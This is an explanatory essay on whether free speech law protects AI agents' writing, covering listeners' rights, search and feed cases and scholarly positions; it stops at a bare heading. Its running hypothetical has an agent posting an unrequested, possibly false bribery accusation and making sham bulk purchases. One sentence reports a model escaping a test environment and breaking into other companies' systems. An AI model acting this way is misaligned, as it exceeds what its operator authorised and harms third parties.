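# Whether AI agents have speech interests, and whether their operators may invoke them

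## What free speech law protects and who can claim it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on outside systems, such as websites, email accounts and online shops, often without a human approving each step. Agents now write posts, reviews, complaints and accusations that nobody chose word by word. Whether free speech law protects this writing, and for whose sake, is unsettled. Most of the argument so far has been in the United States, under the First Amendment.

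A hypothetical case helps distinguish the parties. A novelist tells an AI agent to "promote my book". The agent finds a hostile review and posts on a readers' forum that the reviewer takes money from a rival publisher. The novelist did not ask for this post or see it before it went up. The reviewer wants damages, the forum's owner wants to remove the agent, and a state legislator who hears about the post drafts a bill to ban others like it.

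Four parties might object to all this on free speech grounds. The first is the agent, which produced the words. The second is the novelist, who is the agent's operator, the person who started it, instructed it and can stop it. The third is the developer, the company that trained the model and shaped what it will and will not write. The fourth is the forum's readers, who may want to know whether reviewers take bribes.

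Their claims rest on different interests. A speaker interest is the interest in being free to express oneself, and the agent, the novelist and the developer would each have to show one. A listener interest is the interest in being free to receive information and ideas, whoever their source is, and the forum's readers need only that. (A person chatting with an AI system has both, since they type the question and read the answer.)

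### Whom the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a privately owned forum can delete an AI agent's post or ban the agent without violating it. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) describes free speech as traditionally a right against government interference, though he also cites philosophers such as Matthew Kramer, who argues that the big social media platforms have become public forums and owe their users the same restraint as the government. American law leans against Kramer's view. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression.

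The First Amendment can apply to a lawsuit between two private people. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes the case that settled this, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama argued that the First Amendment did not apply because one private party was suing another. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a state uses its power when its courts apply its law to punish speech. The reviewer's suit against the novelist and the legislator's bill therefore both raise First Amendment questions, but the forum's ban does not.

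### Coverage and protection

People often confuse First Amendment coverage with protection. Coverage is whether the amendment applies to something at all. If it does, the question of protection is whether the government may restrict that thing anyway, and under what test.

A great deal hangs on coverage. If the output of generative AI is not speech, *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out, the government has wide latitude to regulate it as it sees fit. If it is speech, the government has to justify itself, and how hard that is depends on the law in question:

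- Under strict scrutiny, which applies to laws that single out speech for its content, the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as the Supreme Court restated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts commonly apply to rules that ignore content, a law must further an important government interest by means substantially related to it.
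- The unprotected categories are a few historic kinds of speech, among them fraud, defamation and "fighting words", which the government may restrict for their content without automatically facing strict scrutiny.

If the legislator's bill forbids agents to criticise reviewers but leaves them free to praise them, it restricts speech by content and, worse, by viewpoint. Courts almost always strike such rules down. A bill that capped the number of posts any automated account could make in an hour, whatever the posts said, would probably face only the intermediate test. The accusation of bribery, if false, may well be defamation, so a court could find that the First Amendment covers the agent's post and still hold somebody liable for it. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues for covering many chatbot outputs on these terms. Legislators and courts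 could still act, but they would have to weigh the chilling effect on speech.

### The right to receive information

The First Amendment does not mention listeners. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* notes that when the Supreme Court first held that a federal statute violated the amendment, the plaintiffs were recipients of mail.

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a 1962 statute that had the Post Office hold back unsealed foreign mail that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and, if it wasn't returned within 20 days, assumed the addressee did not want the publication. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued instead of returning the card when the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that making people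 ask the government for their mail abridged their own rights as addressees, because a schoolteacher without tenure or a person with a security clearance might well hesitate to ask.

Justice Brennan wrote in his concurrence that if the addressees had relied on the senders' rights, they would have needed permission to assert someone else's rights and would have had to show that the Constitution protects a foreign government's propaganda. They avoided both requirements by claiming a right of their own. The Free Speech Center's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* reads the whole Court as having taken this approach to avoid deciding whether foreign governments have First Amendment rights. The forum's readers could likewise assert their own rights to challenge a law against agents' posts, without a judge having to decide whether an agent has rights.

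Eleven years later, in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court extended the idea to advertising. Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise prescription drug prices. In Richmond, 40 tablets of one drug cost between $2.59 and $6.00, depending on the pharmacy. Customers challenged the rule. They were a woman who needed prescription drugs every day and two organisations with many members who used them. The Court held that they could assert a right to receive the price information, even though they could have phoned pharmacies for it. It also held that Virginia could not protect people by keeping them ignorant, and that the pharmacists' profit motive did not remove the advertising's protection.

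The opinion is awkward to apply to agents because, as the Court wrote, "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." Where there is one, the Court added, the protection extends to the recipients as well. In Virginia both sides had agreed that some pharmacies would advertise if the law let them, and in *Lamont* people had written and edited the magazine. Neither case involved words that no person had chosen. One could call the novelist the willing speaker, but the novelist was willing to have a book promoted, which is quite different from being willing to accuse a named person of corruption.

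The other reply is that the source should not matter. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that readers can gain at least as much from an AI program as from commercial advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda, all of which courts protect largely for the listeners' sake. This argument seems right for much of what agents write, but it is much weaker for the post about the reviewer if the accusation is false. The Court stressed in the pharmacy case that nobody had called the banned advertisements false or misleading.

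International law explicitly protects the right to receive information, which American judges had to infer. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, gives everyone the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds" through any medium they choose. An operator such as the novelist can invoke this by describing the agent as a chosen medium. The agent itself has little claim under the treaty, whose preamble derives its rights from the dignity of the human person. The reviewer can also invoke Article 19, because it allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for certain aims, the first of which is respect for the rights or reputations of others. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation.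 In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise protects receiving information, and Brown cites the legal scholar Marco Bassini, who sees no apparent reason to exclude AI-generated content from constitutional coverage.

### Which reasons for free speech need a human speaker

Behind the doctrine lie several reasons for protecting speech at all, and they do not all carry over to a machine.

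Of the justifications for free speech, self-expression applies least well to AI agents. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Brown discusses, holds that people need speech to develop a mental life of their own and to become distinct individuals. If that is why speech matters, the justification requires someone who develops in this way. Navaroli (2026) makes a related objection in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, arguing that a language model strings words together by probability, with no intent to communicate, so its output is words and not speech. An operator can claim self-expression for a message they wrote or adopted, but the claim weakens the less they had to do with the words. The argument can also be made on behalf of readers, since people form their beliefs partly by reading. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that this version depends on whether a language model's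 output in fact enhances somebody's autonomy.

Democratic debate needs informed citizens, but it is not obvious that all their sources must be human. A voter can learn from an agent's post that a bridge is unsafe. An agent's post can also help in the search for truth, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who produced it. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court named two commitments behind the First Amendment: the right of each American to speak their mind, and faith in the free marketplace of ideas as the best means of finding truth. An agent's post has a place in that marketplace even if the agent has no mind.

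But these two reasons justify protecting agents' posts only so far as the posts help people to find things out and govern themselves. Brown argues, in discussing social media algorithms, that anyone who values free speech for its results has a reason to regulate whatever prevents them. If a thousand agents posted invented scandals about reviewers, the forum's readers would know less than before. According to Mei (2026), the Supreme Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information towards protecting the editorial autonomy of whoever controls the channel, which risks separating the First Amendment from its democratic purposes.

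Distrust of government is a reason to protect speech even when there is no speaker, human or otherwise, because the danger comes from the censor. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that this would make the Commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that such a judgment depends on viewpoint. The objection applies equally if the AI system is only a tool. Distrust of government is therefore probably the strongest reason to protect what agents write, though it gives no support to a claim by the agent and little to one by its operator.

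### Speech and conduct

Suppose the novelist's agent also buys 200 copies of the novel to push it up a bestseller list, and files a complaint asking the forum to remove the bad review. Buying the copies is conduct rather than speech, and a rule against sham purchases is unrelated to any message. The complaint is harder to classify because it expresses an opinion but also starts a procedure, and a false statement in it could be part of a fraud.

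Courts can treat conduct as expression if the person means it to convey a message and the audience is likely to understand it, which is why flag burning is covered. But a government cannot turn speech into conduct by relabelling it. In *Chiles*, Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it defended the ban as a regulation of professional treatment that affected speech only incidentally. The lower courts agreed and applied the most lenient test. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one because this counsellor only talked with her clients. It left room for laws that restrict speech only because it is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, and for laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message.

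The form of an agent's output is a poor guide to whether it is protected speech. An agent built on a language model does everything by producing text, including placing the orders that a shop's computer carries out. Lyons cites a federal appeals court that held computer code to be speech because it can convey information people can understand. Taken alone, that reasoning might seem to cover the 200 purchases. Tone, who writes for the free speech group FIRE and is wary of broad liability for AI developers, proposes asking whether the liability targets the system's expression or its actions. His example of action is an OpenAI model that escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. He thinks ordinary tort law can apply there and the First Amendment may be less relevant. But he notes that the same model may also power a chatbot, so a single system can both express and act,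 as happened within one afternoon in the novelist's case.

Three lawyers discussed these questions at a Capitol Hill briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) on September 22, 2026. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called the chatbot case "pretty straightforward". He put listeners' rights first, people's right to use tools of speech second (a state may not single out a newspaper's ink and paper for a tax), and, deliberately, AI companies' rights in how they design their products last. He said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but people today have a right to read him. The comparison shows that a source doesn't need rights for people to have a right to read it. It is weaker evidence that the source need not be a person, since Aristotle was a person who chose to speak. Barthold conceded that agents are a more complicated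 case.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, agreed that robots have no First Amendment rights and that chatbot users plainly do. She was much less sure what, "if anything", the First Amendment has to do with an agent that makes a mistake when buying someone's airline tickets. She also asked who would be responsible for harm when one company builds a system, another deploys it and a third supplies its safety policies.

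Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) saw the greatest danger in officials who want to control which viewpoints people encounter. But she said that even with chatbots, some of what developers do in building them is expressive and a lot of it is not, and the hard part will be telling them apart.

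## Search rankings and social media feeds as their owners' speech

Long before AI agents existed, companies argued in court that the output of their search engines, and later their social media feeds, was their own speech. These systems mostly sort what other people have written. The cases are the main American precedents on whether a company can speak through a machine, so a developer or operator who claims an agent's words as its own speech will have to argue from them.

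### Search King and the ranking as an opinion

In 2002 a company called Search King sued Google in federal court in Oklahoma, accusing it of interfering with Search King's contracts. Google scored web pages with a formula called PageRank, which raised a page's score when highly ranked pages linked to it. Search King sold advertisements and links on highly ranked sites and used PageRank to set its prices. Google said this trade undermined the integrity of its rankings, and it lowered the scores of Search King's own sites, which then lost visitors.

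The court refused Search King an injunction in January 2003. According to Samson's summary, *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the court reasoned that a PageRank is an opinion about how significant a site is for a given search, and that other search engines use other methods and reach other opinions. It held that Google could not be liable for such an opinion because nobody could prove it false. The court dismissed the case that May. Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* quotes the court's view that the rankings were "fundamentally subjective in nature".

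The obvious difficulty with calling PageRank scores opinions is that a formula produced them. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* pointed out at the time that a PageRank need not directly reflect anyone's judgment, except in the sense that the formula pools the judgments of everyone who makes web pages. A commenter who claimed to be Search King's lawyer noted that Google had patented PageRank, and asked how one invents an opinion. According to the court's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2006), the plaintiff in a later case quoted Google's website as promising "no human involvement or manipulation of results".

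In Search King's case, though, Google admitted that it had lowered the score on purpose and that its normal formula had not produced it. That was a human judgment about a particular business, which is much easier to call an opinion than a formula's routine output. The court did not need this distinction, because it treated every PageRank as an opinion.

### The argument over search results in 2012 and 2013

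Nine years later, Google's competitors were accusing it of favouring its own pages in search results, and Google commissioned a paper on whether the First Amendment would stop the government from intervening. Volokh and Falk (2012), in *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, compared a search engine to a newspaper that picks stories from a wire service and decides which go at the top of the front page. People write the software that sorts the results, and Google's engineers, for example, decided that links from other sites were a good measure of a page's value. Volokh and Falk therefore argued that the results are the company's speech, just as an article by a newspaper's employee is the newspaper's speech. They added that automation makes the results more useful to readers, which strengthens the case for protecting them.

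In *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), Stuart Minor Benjamin reached a similar result by asking whether an algorithm's output carries a substantive message that somebody sends and a recipient can recognise. A search ranking does, because it shows the user which pages the company considers most useful, but an algorithm that only speeds data through a network does not. Benjamin thought that output produced by a computer still carries a message so long as people make the substantive editorial decisions. He left more room for general laws such as antitrust law than did Volokh and Falk, who thought such laws could never dictate what a search engine displays.

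Tim Wu disagreed in *Machine Speech* (2013). He argued that courts had long denied First Amendment coverage to communication that mainly served a function, without quite admitting it. He distinguished blog posts and video games, which present ideas to an audience, from telephone networks, which carry other people's messages, and navigation charts, which help users perform a task. Wu would have denied coverage to software that resembled the networks or charts, and he thought search engines were closer to charts than to blog posts. He feared that companies would otherwise use free speech claims to escape ordinary regulation of their products.

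Volokh and Falk had already tried to answer this objection. They conceded that the government may regulate text that works mechanically, such as a computer virus on a web page. Courts had also allowed people to recover damages from the makers of faulty aeronautical charts, because a pilot simply applies a chart. But a court had protected the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, and Volokh and Falk thought search results were more like the encyclopedia, since people read them at leisure and often sceptically. That fairly describes someone comparing ten links, but it fits an AI agent less well, because an agent often acts on its own output, or passes it to other software, before anybody reads it.

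### Zhang v. Baidu

In *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (Furman, 2014), a group of New York residents who promoted democracy in China sued the company behind China's largest search engine. They alleged that Baidu was blocking their articles and videos from its results in the United States, in cooperation with the Chinese government. Google and Bing listed the same material. The plaintiffs called the blocking discrimination, brought eight claims under civil rights laws and asked for $16 million. Judge Furman dismissed the case.

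Furman started from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Hurley* (1995), it held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group, even though the organisers let in nearly everyone else and had not made the floats. Furman concluded that speakers may decide what to leave out, even if they have no coherent message and did not write the material. He saw "a strong argument" that these principles protect search results from most lawsuits and regulation. He also agreed with Volokh and Falk that algorithms contain their engineers' judgments.

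Furman did not decide the case on that broad ground, however. The plaintiffs alleged that Baidu had purposely designed its algorithms to exclude writing about democracy, and this was enough to make the exclusion an editorial decision. The allegation also defeated the argument that Baidu was discriminating and not speaking, since the plaintiffs were complaining that Baidu favoured some political speech over other political speech. Furman distinguished *Turner* (1994), in which the Supreme Court had given cable companies weaker protection, partly because a cable company could cut a broadcaster off from its subscribers altogether. Baidu had no such power, because users could easily find the excluded work on Google.

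*Baidu's Political Censorship is Protected by First Amendment, but Raises Broader Issues*, from the Digital Media Law Project, called the *Zhang* opinion the most thorough and persuasive on search bias so far. The opinion drew heavily on the paper Google had commissioned, citing it twelve times by the count of Mayer Brown, the authors' law firm. As a trial court's decision, it binds no other court. In both *Zhang* and *Search King*, someone at the search company had singled out particular material to push down or keep out of the results.

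### Moody v. NetChoice and the curated feed

The Supreme Court took up automated curation ten years after *Zhang*. In 2021 Texas had forbidden the largest social media platforms to "censor" users for their viewpoints, including by removing, demoting or labelling their posts. Florida had passed a similar law. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, while another upheld Texas's, holding that moderating posts was not speech.

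In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings on a procedural ground. The challengers had attacked the laws as a whole, and neither appeals court had worked out what the laws applied to besides social media feeds, such as direct messages or customer reviews on Etsy. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion also explained why the ruling on the Texas law was wrong about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

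Kagan argued that each feed is a compilation, like a newspaper's opinion page. The platforms publish rules about what they disfavour, from hate speech to false claims about elections, and write algorithms to apply them. These choices express beliefs about which messages are appropriate. It did not matter that the platforms carry most of what users post, because the parade organisers in *Hurley* had been lenient too. Facebook still removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its feed in one quarter of 2021. It also did not matter that nobody would mistake a user's post for Facebook's own view. Kagan contrasted the feeds with a shopping mall that had to admit people handing out leaflets, and with law schools that had to host military recruiters. Those hosts were not expressing anything, so requiring them to admit others did not change any message of theirs. Texas wanted a better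 balance of opinions, but that could not justify its law, because a state may not alter private speech to improve the mix.

The majority limited all this in a footnote, saying it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standards about content. Readers have since disagreed about how much the decision protects. EFF says that a platform's selection and recommendation of posts is inherently expressive. EPIC took the opposite view, reading the decision narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*.

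### Justice Barrett's questions

Only five justices joined the part of the opinion that applied these principles to the feeds. Amy Coney Barrett was one of them, so the doubts in her concurrence carry unusual weight.

In her concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), Justice Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting without human involvement. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked what happens if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove whatever is "hateful". If a large language model determines what counts as hateful, she asked, has a person with First Amendment rights chosen not to express a particular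 view?

Barrett did not answer, but her examples suggest a test based on whether a person or the software decided which ideas to exclude. Automation alone makes no difference, since software can do nearly all the work in the example of the candidate. A court would first identify the judgment that a law interferes with, such as that a certain post is too hateful to show, and then ask whether a person made that judgment in advance and the software carried it out, or whether the software had to make it. Someone who bans posts promoting a candidate can predict fairly well which posts will be removed, but someone who bans "hateful" posts may not be able to, and two models given the same instruction might delete different posts.

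How much an owner decides is clearly a matter of degree. An owner who gives the model forty pages of definitions and examples, and checks its work against them, has decided far more than one who types a single word. Barrett doesn't indicate in her opinion how much is enough. Her test is also hard to reconcile with ordinary publishing. If a newspaper's owner told an editor to keep hateful letters out and never looked at the letters page again, the First Amendment would undoubtedly still protect the page. The best answer is probably that the editor is a person with First Amendment rights and the model isn't, but then the test depends on who receives the instruction as well as on how much the instruction settles.

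The concurrence has been influential, but commentators disagree about it. Volokh, in Reason (2025), agreed with the Court that platforms have the same broad power over curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but said Barrett's examples might be exceptions. Barthold, in the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, called the concurrence "oddly popular, wholly wrong". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on her idea of attenuation to argue that machine output should be protected to the extent that it predictably carries out people's expressive choices. It notes that at least one district court has already used her approach against a chatbot company.

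Barrett also wrote that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and asked whether foreign control of a platform's moderation might matter. Furman had thought it irrelevant whether Baidu was following the Chinese government's wishes. A court following Barrett's view might now ask more about who at Baidu made the decision, and where.

### The San Jose ruling on recommendations

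In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose had to decide the question that the *Moody* footnote left open. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors unless a parent gives verifiable consent. The term covers feeds that recommend other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. It does not cover posts the user has expressly requested, such as those from a chosen creator.

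The trade group NetChoice had lost an earlier challenge in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 2025. That court said feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them, and that placing a company on this spectrum required facts about its feed. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately. Davila (2026) refused to block the law in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*.

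Davila examined how the companies build their feeds. Software first removes or demotes posts that break the company's written rules, then ranks what remains. Meta's models, for example, estimate how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combine the estimates into one score. Each company said its feed conveyed a message, roughly that the company thought the user would find these posts interesting. Davila held that this reflected the user's own interests and was not an expressive message.

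Davila took his main image, a sentence with a blank in it, from a lawyer's remark at the hearing. The company tells its users that it is showing them something because it finds it interesting, but it has not chosen what fills the blank. When the same company bans nudity, people at the company fill in the blank. The ban also expresses a moral judgment, while a run of cat videos doesn't show whether the company's board likes cats. Davila thought courts could separate ranking from moderation, so he concluded that California could regulate the ranking and leave the moderation alone. His conclusion is one answer to the question, raised earlier in Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, of what *Moody* meant for an algorithm that does both.

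The ruling drew quick criticism. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), complained that Davila relied on a footnote in which the Supreme Court had declined to consider the matter and on a question that Barrett had never explored. That is true, but Davila acknowledged that *Moody* had not settled the issue, and he still had to decide it. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, saw the ruling as a blow both to the platforms and to minors who want to find lawful content efficiently. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, gave EFF's argument that the law violates teenagers' own rights by keeping other users' recommended posts from them. This may be the stronger argument, since it would hold even if the feed conveyed nothing on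 Meta's behalf. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the ruling and described the features that maximise engagement as a choice made without regard to content (EPIC, 2026).

Davila's reasoning also seems to apply to search engines. Volokh and Falk defended search results as speech because they reflect engineers' judgment about what users will find useful, which is very close to the message that Davila found inexpressive. Davila's reasoning may therefore undermine the broader theory that Furman found persuasive, but not the outcome in *Zhang*, because Baidu's message had a specific subject, the democracy movement.

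The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the law during the appeals, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### Choices of design and choices of message

In "Algorithmic Speech", summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, the Vanderbilt professors Francesca Procaccini (law) and Wendy Tam (computer science) argue that algorithms for recommending or generating content are expressive because people build their values into them at every stage. In their example, TikTok's algorithm gives a video 1 point for a like, 3 for a share and 5 for a rewatch, and someone had to choose those weights. They extend the argument to unpredictable systems. On their view, even a surprising output from a machine-learning model carries out its developers' intentions,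 because they deliberately put randomness into it.

Davila had rejected a version of this argument. The companies told him that their employees made expressive decisions throughout, including the decision to maximise engagement. He replied that human involvement at various points does not make an inexpressive message expressive, and that setting such a goal is not itself a message. A radio station that plays its record collection on shuffle has chosen the records and the shuffling, but not which song follows which. People also build their values into cars and vending machines. If that were enough for First Amendment coverage, most product regulation would raise a free speech question.

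In the Vanderbilt professors' favour, *Hurley* and *Moody* do not require a compiler to have a particular message in mind. The practical objection is also somewhat weaker because the professors propose so little protection. They would uphold a regulation of algorithms if it serves an important interest in health, safety or individual autonomy, is unrelated to suppressing viewpoints, and restricts no more than current technology makes necessary. Rules that switched engagement-based feeds off unless a user asked for them would pass. SB 976 might well pass too, so Davila and the professors could both let California enforce it even if they disagreed entirely about whether a feed is speech.

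### From ranking posts to generating text

The judges in *Search King* and *Zhang* had to work to find a message in an ordered list of links, whereas an AI agent's claim that a book reviewer takes bribes obviously has one. But it is unclear whose message the agent's claim is. That was hardly an issue in the ranking cases, because only the company could have been expressing anything by the order of the links.

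The posts in a feed also have human authors. If Davila is right and a recommendation is not Meta's speech, the recommended video is still the speech of whoever made it. But if a court holds that an agent's post is not the speech of its developer or operator, the post may have no human speaker, and any claim to protection would have to come from its readers.

Developers' best analogy is between a platform's community standards and the rules about what a model will refuse to write. A company that trains its model not to praise Nazi ideology has made the kind of judgment that *Moody* protects. A state that required the model to write such praise would be acting much as Texas did. This argument protects the refusal, but it does not follow that everything the model does write is the company's speech. Facebook's ban on nudity doesn't make Facebook the author of the holiday photographs it allows.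 An editor can also look at items before choosing among them, whereas nobody at the developer could have read an agent's post before the agent wrote it.

The operator's position depends on the instruction. If the novelist in the earlier example had told the agent to accuse the reviewer of taking bribes, the agent would have carried out a human choice even if it picked every word itself, like the algorithm that deletes posts promoting a candidate. "Promote my book" is more like "remove hateful content". It is arguably vaguer, because "hateful" describes a kind of message, while the novelist named only a goal and left the agent to decide what to say.

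## Two scholarly answers on generative AI: protected for its users and makers, or not protected

If neither the developer nor the operator chose what an AI agent wrote, the best remaining argument for protecting the text is that somebody may want to read it. Law professors made this argument before modern chatbots existed. In 2016 Toni Massaro and Helen Norton asked how First Amendment law would treat speech that a computer produced with no person directing it, and found surprisingly few obstacles to protecting that speech. In *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017), Massaro, Norton and Kaminski addressed objections to this claim and remarked on a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment law.

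*AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces the position of Massaro and her colleagues to two tendencies in the case law. Courts increasingly care about the value of speech to listeners, and they want to limit government suppression. Neither concern requires a human speaker. Massaro and her colleagues were writing about hypothetical machines that could really think, and they said the First Amendment might protect such a machine's own speech. The best-known defence of today's AI output keeps their argument about listeners but drops the claim that the machine's own speech might be protected.

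### Protection through the people around the program

That defence is *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They concede that AI programs have no constitutional rights and, as far as anyone can tell, no self to express. But they argue that the First Amendment protects "speech" and not just speakers, so a law that restricts a program's output can violate the amendment if it harms people who do have rights. They consider the companies that make the programs, the people who read the output and the people who use the programs to write.

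A company chooses the texts on which it trains a model and then uses people's feedback to adjust the answers. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compare this to a publisher who sets up a newspaper, hires reporters and gives them procedures to follow. They say they are uneasy about the comparison, because companies do many things that influence what they say, such as firing employees, and the First Amendment can't protect all such actions. Reporters also know what they are writing, whereas quite possibly nobody at an AI company has seen or imagined a particular answer. The law professor Dan Burk has likened AI text to patterns in clouds, in which people find a meaning that nobody put there. The three scholars reply that companies design models to produce things people understand, and that someone who carefully tunes a model to reflect personal views may well be speaking through it. They leave open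 whether a maker's rights extend to output that no one could have predicted.

They can leave this open because they think readers have a better claim. They argue that free speech is supposed to help people govern themselves, find the truth and think for themselves, and that people do all this partly by reading. The Supreme Court has accordingly protected readers even when the speaker's own rights were doubtful. What a reader gains from a text doesn't depend on whether its author could have sued over it. They conclude that a state that stopped AI programs from criticising the government or discussing abortion would violate its residents' rights, even if the programs and their makers had none.

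Volokh, Lemley and Henderson also address an objection based on John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. They say an AI program believes nothing. But a devil's advocate doesn't believe his argument either, they point out, and the law doesn't withdraw protection from people who argue a case insincerely or impartially report what others think.

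Their last argument concerns users as writers. People use AI programs to research, draft and fill gaps in their writing. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record police officers in public. A camera has no speech of its own, but its owner can publish what it records. The three authors argue that AI programs are tools of the same kind, and that the First Amendment should protect their use as it protects the use of cameras. They acknowledge that a person with a camera decides what to record, but reply that a person using an AI program also decides what to ask.

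### Salib's argument that the output is nobody's protected speech

Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, arrives at the opposite answer by elimination. His argument runs as follows:

1. Output is protected speech only if it is a communication from someone who has First Amendment rights.
2. AI systems have no such rights. American law doesn't even give them to most human beings, since foreigners outside the United States have none.
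3. The output does not communicate its creators' thoughts, because they build a system that can say almost anything and cannot specify or predict what it will say.
4. It does not communicate the user's thoughts, because people generally ask a model for something they haven't already thought of.
5. It is not the company's speech, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, and none of these people is speaking.
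6. The output is therefore nobody's protected speech, although people may still have a weaker, protected interest in hearing it or in using it to produce speech of their own.

Salib's argument depends mostly on his claim about creators. He contrasts AI systems with the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state. The game's designer had something to say about such states and designed the whole game to express it. A chatbot, by contrast, can describe how the western corn rootworm mates even though probably no engineer at its developer knows anything about rootworms. In Salib's view, training a model to be polite and harmless does not make its outputs the developer's speech. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody thinks the mother has said that she loves Aunt Jennifer.

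To consider whether a model's output is its user's speech, Salib imagines that Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem, which GPT-4 actually wrote, mentions cream, which isn't in the traditional recipe. The mistake is Betty's, because Amber has said nothing about cream. If Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, she adopts it, and the chant is her speech. Salib's claim is about a model's output before anyone has read or approved it.

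This is convincing for rootworms and haiku, about which the developer has no view. It is less convincing where the developer has decided something about content, for instance that its model should refuse to praise terrorists. Salib accepts that rating a model's answers during training may be expressive, but he distinguishes the ratings from the answers the model later gives. He also wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*. A developer can now use that decision to argue that at least its model's refusals are the developer's own speech.

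### What this would mean for AI safety laws

Salib's concern is the practical one of regulating AI safety. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters and certify them as safe, so he thinks a safety law has to test the model's outputs and attach consequences to dangerous ones. If those outputs are protected speech, such a law restricts speech based on its content and faces strict scrutiny.

A ban on models that explain how to make the nerve agent VX might survive even strict scrutiny. But users can often get around a model's restrictions, so a regulator would want to intervene when a model gives out a recipe for tear gas or rat poison, because it might later give out something worse. A court applying strict scrutiny could well find this margin of safety too wide. The incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) would be even harder to meet, because it requires speech directed to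 producing imminent lawless action, and with an AI system there may be no one who intended that.

Salib's own theory makes it much easier for the government to restrict AI output. He argues that if a court treats the output as speech by a speaker without rights, the government needs only a legitimate and genuine reason to restrict it. If the court treats the output as a tool for writing, intermediate scrutiny applies. Either way, a law could forbid a company to release a model that gave instructions for chemical weapons during testing.

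False and deceptive output would also be fairly easy to regulate. When a public official sues a person for defamation, the official must prove that the person knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. The Supreme Court imposed this requirement so that fear of a lawsuit would not deter people from saying valuable things, but Salib argues that the law may freely deter a speaker that has no rights.

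He is least confident about laws against bigoted output, because these might single out a viewpoint. He advises cautious legislators to forbid all threats, not only racist ones, and to require that automated decisions be fair in many respects, including race.

### The argument that there is no speech at all

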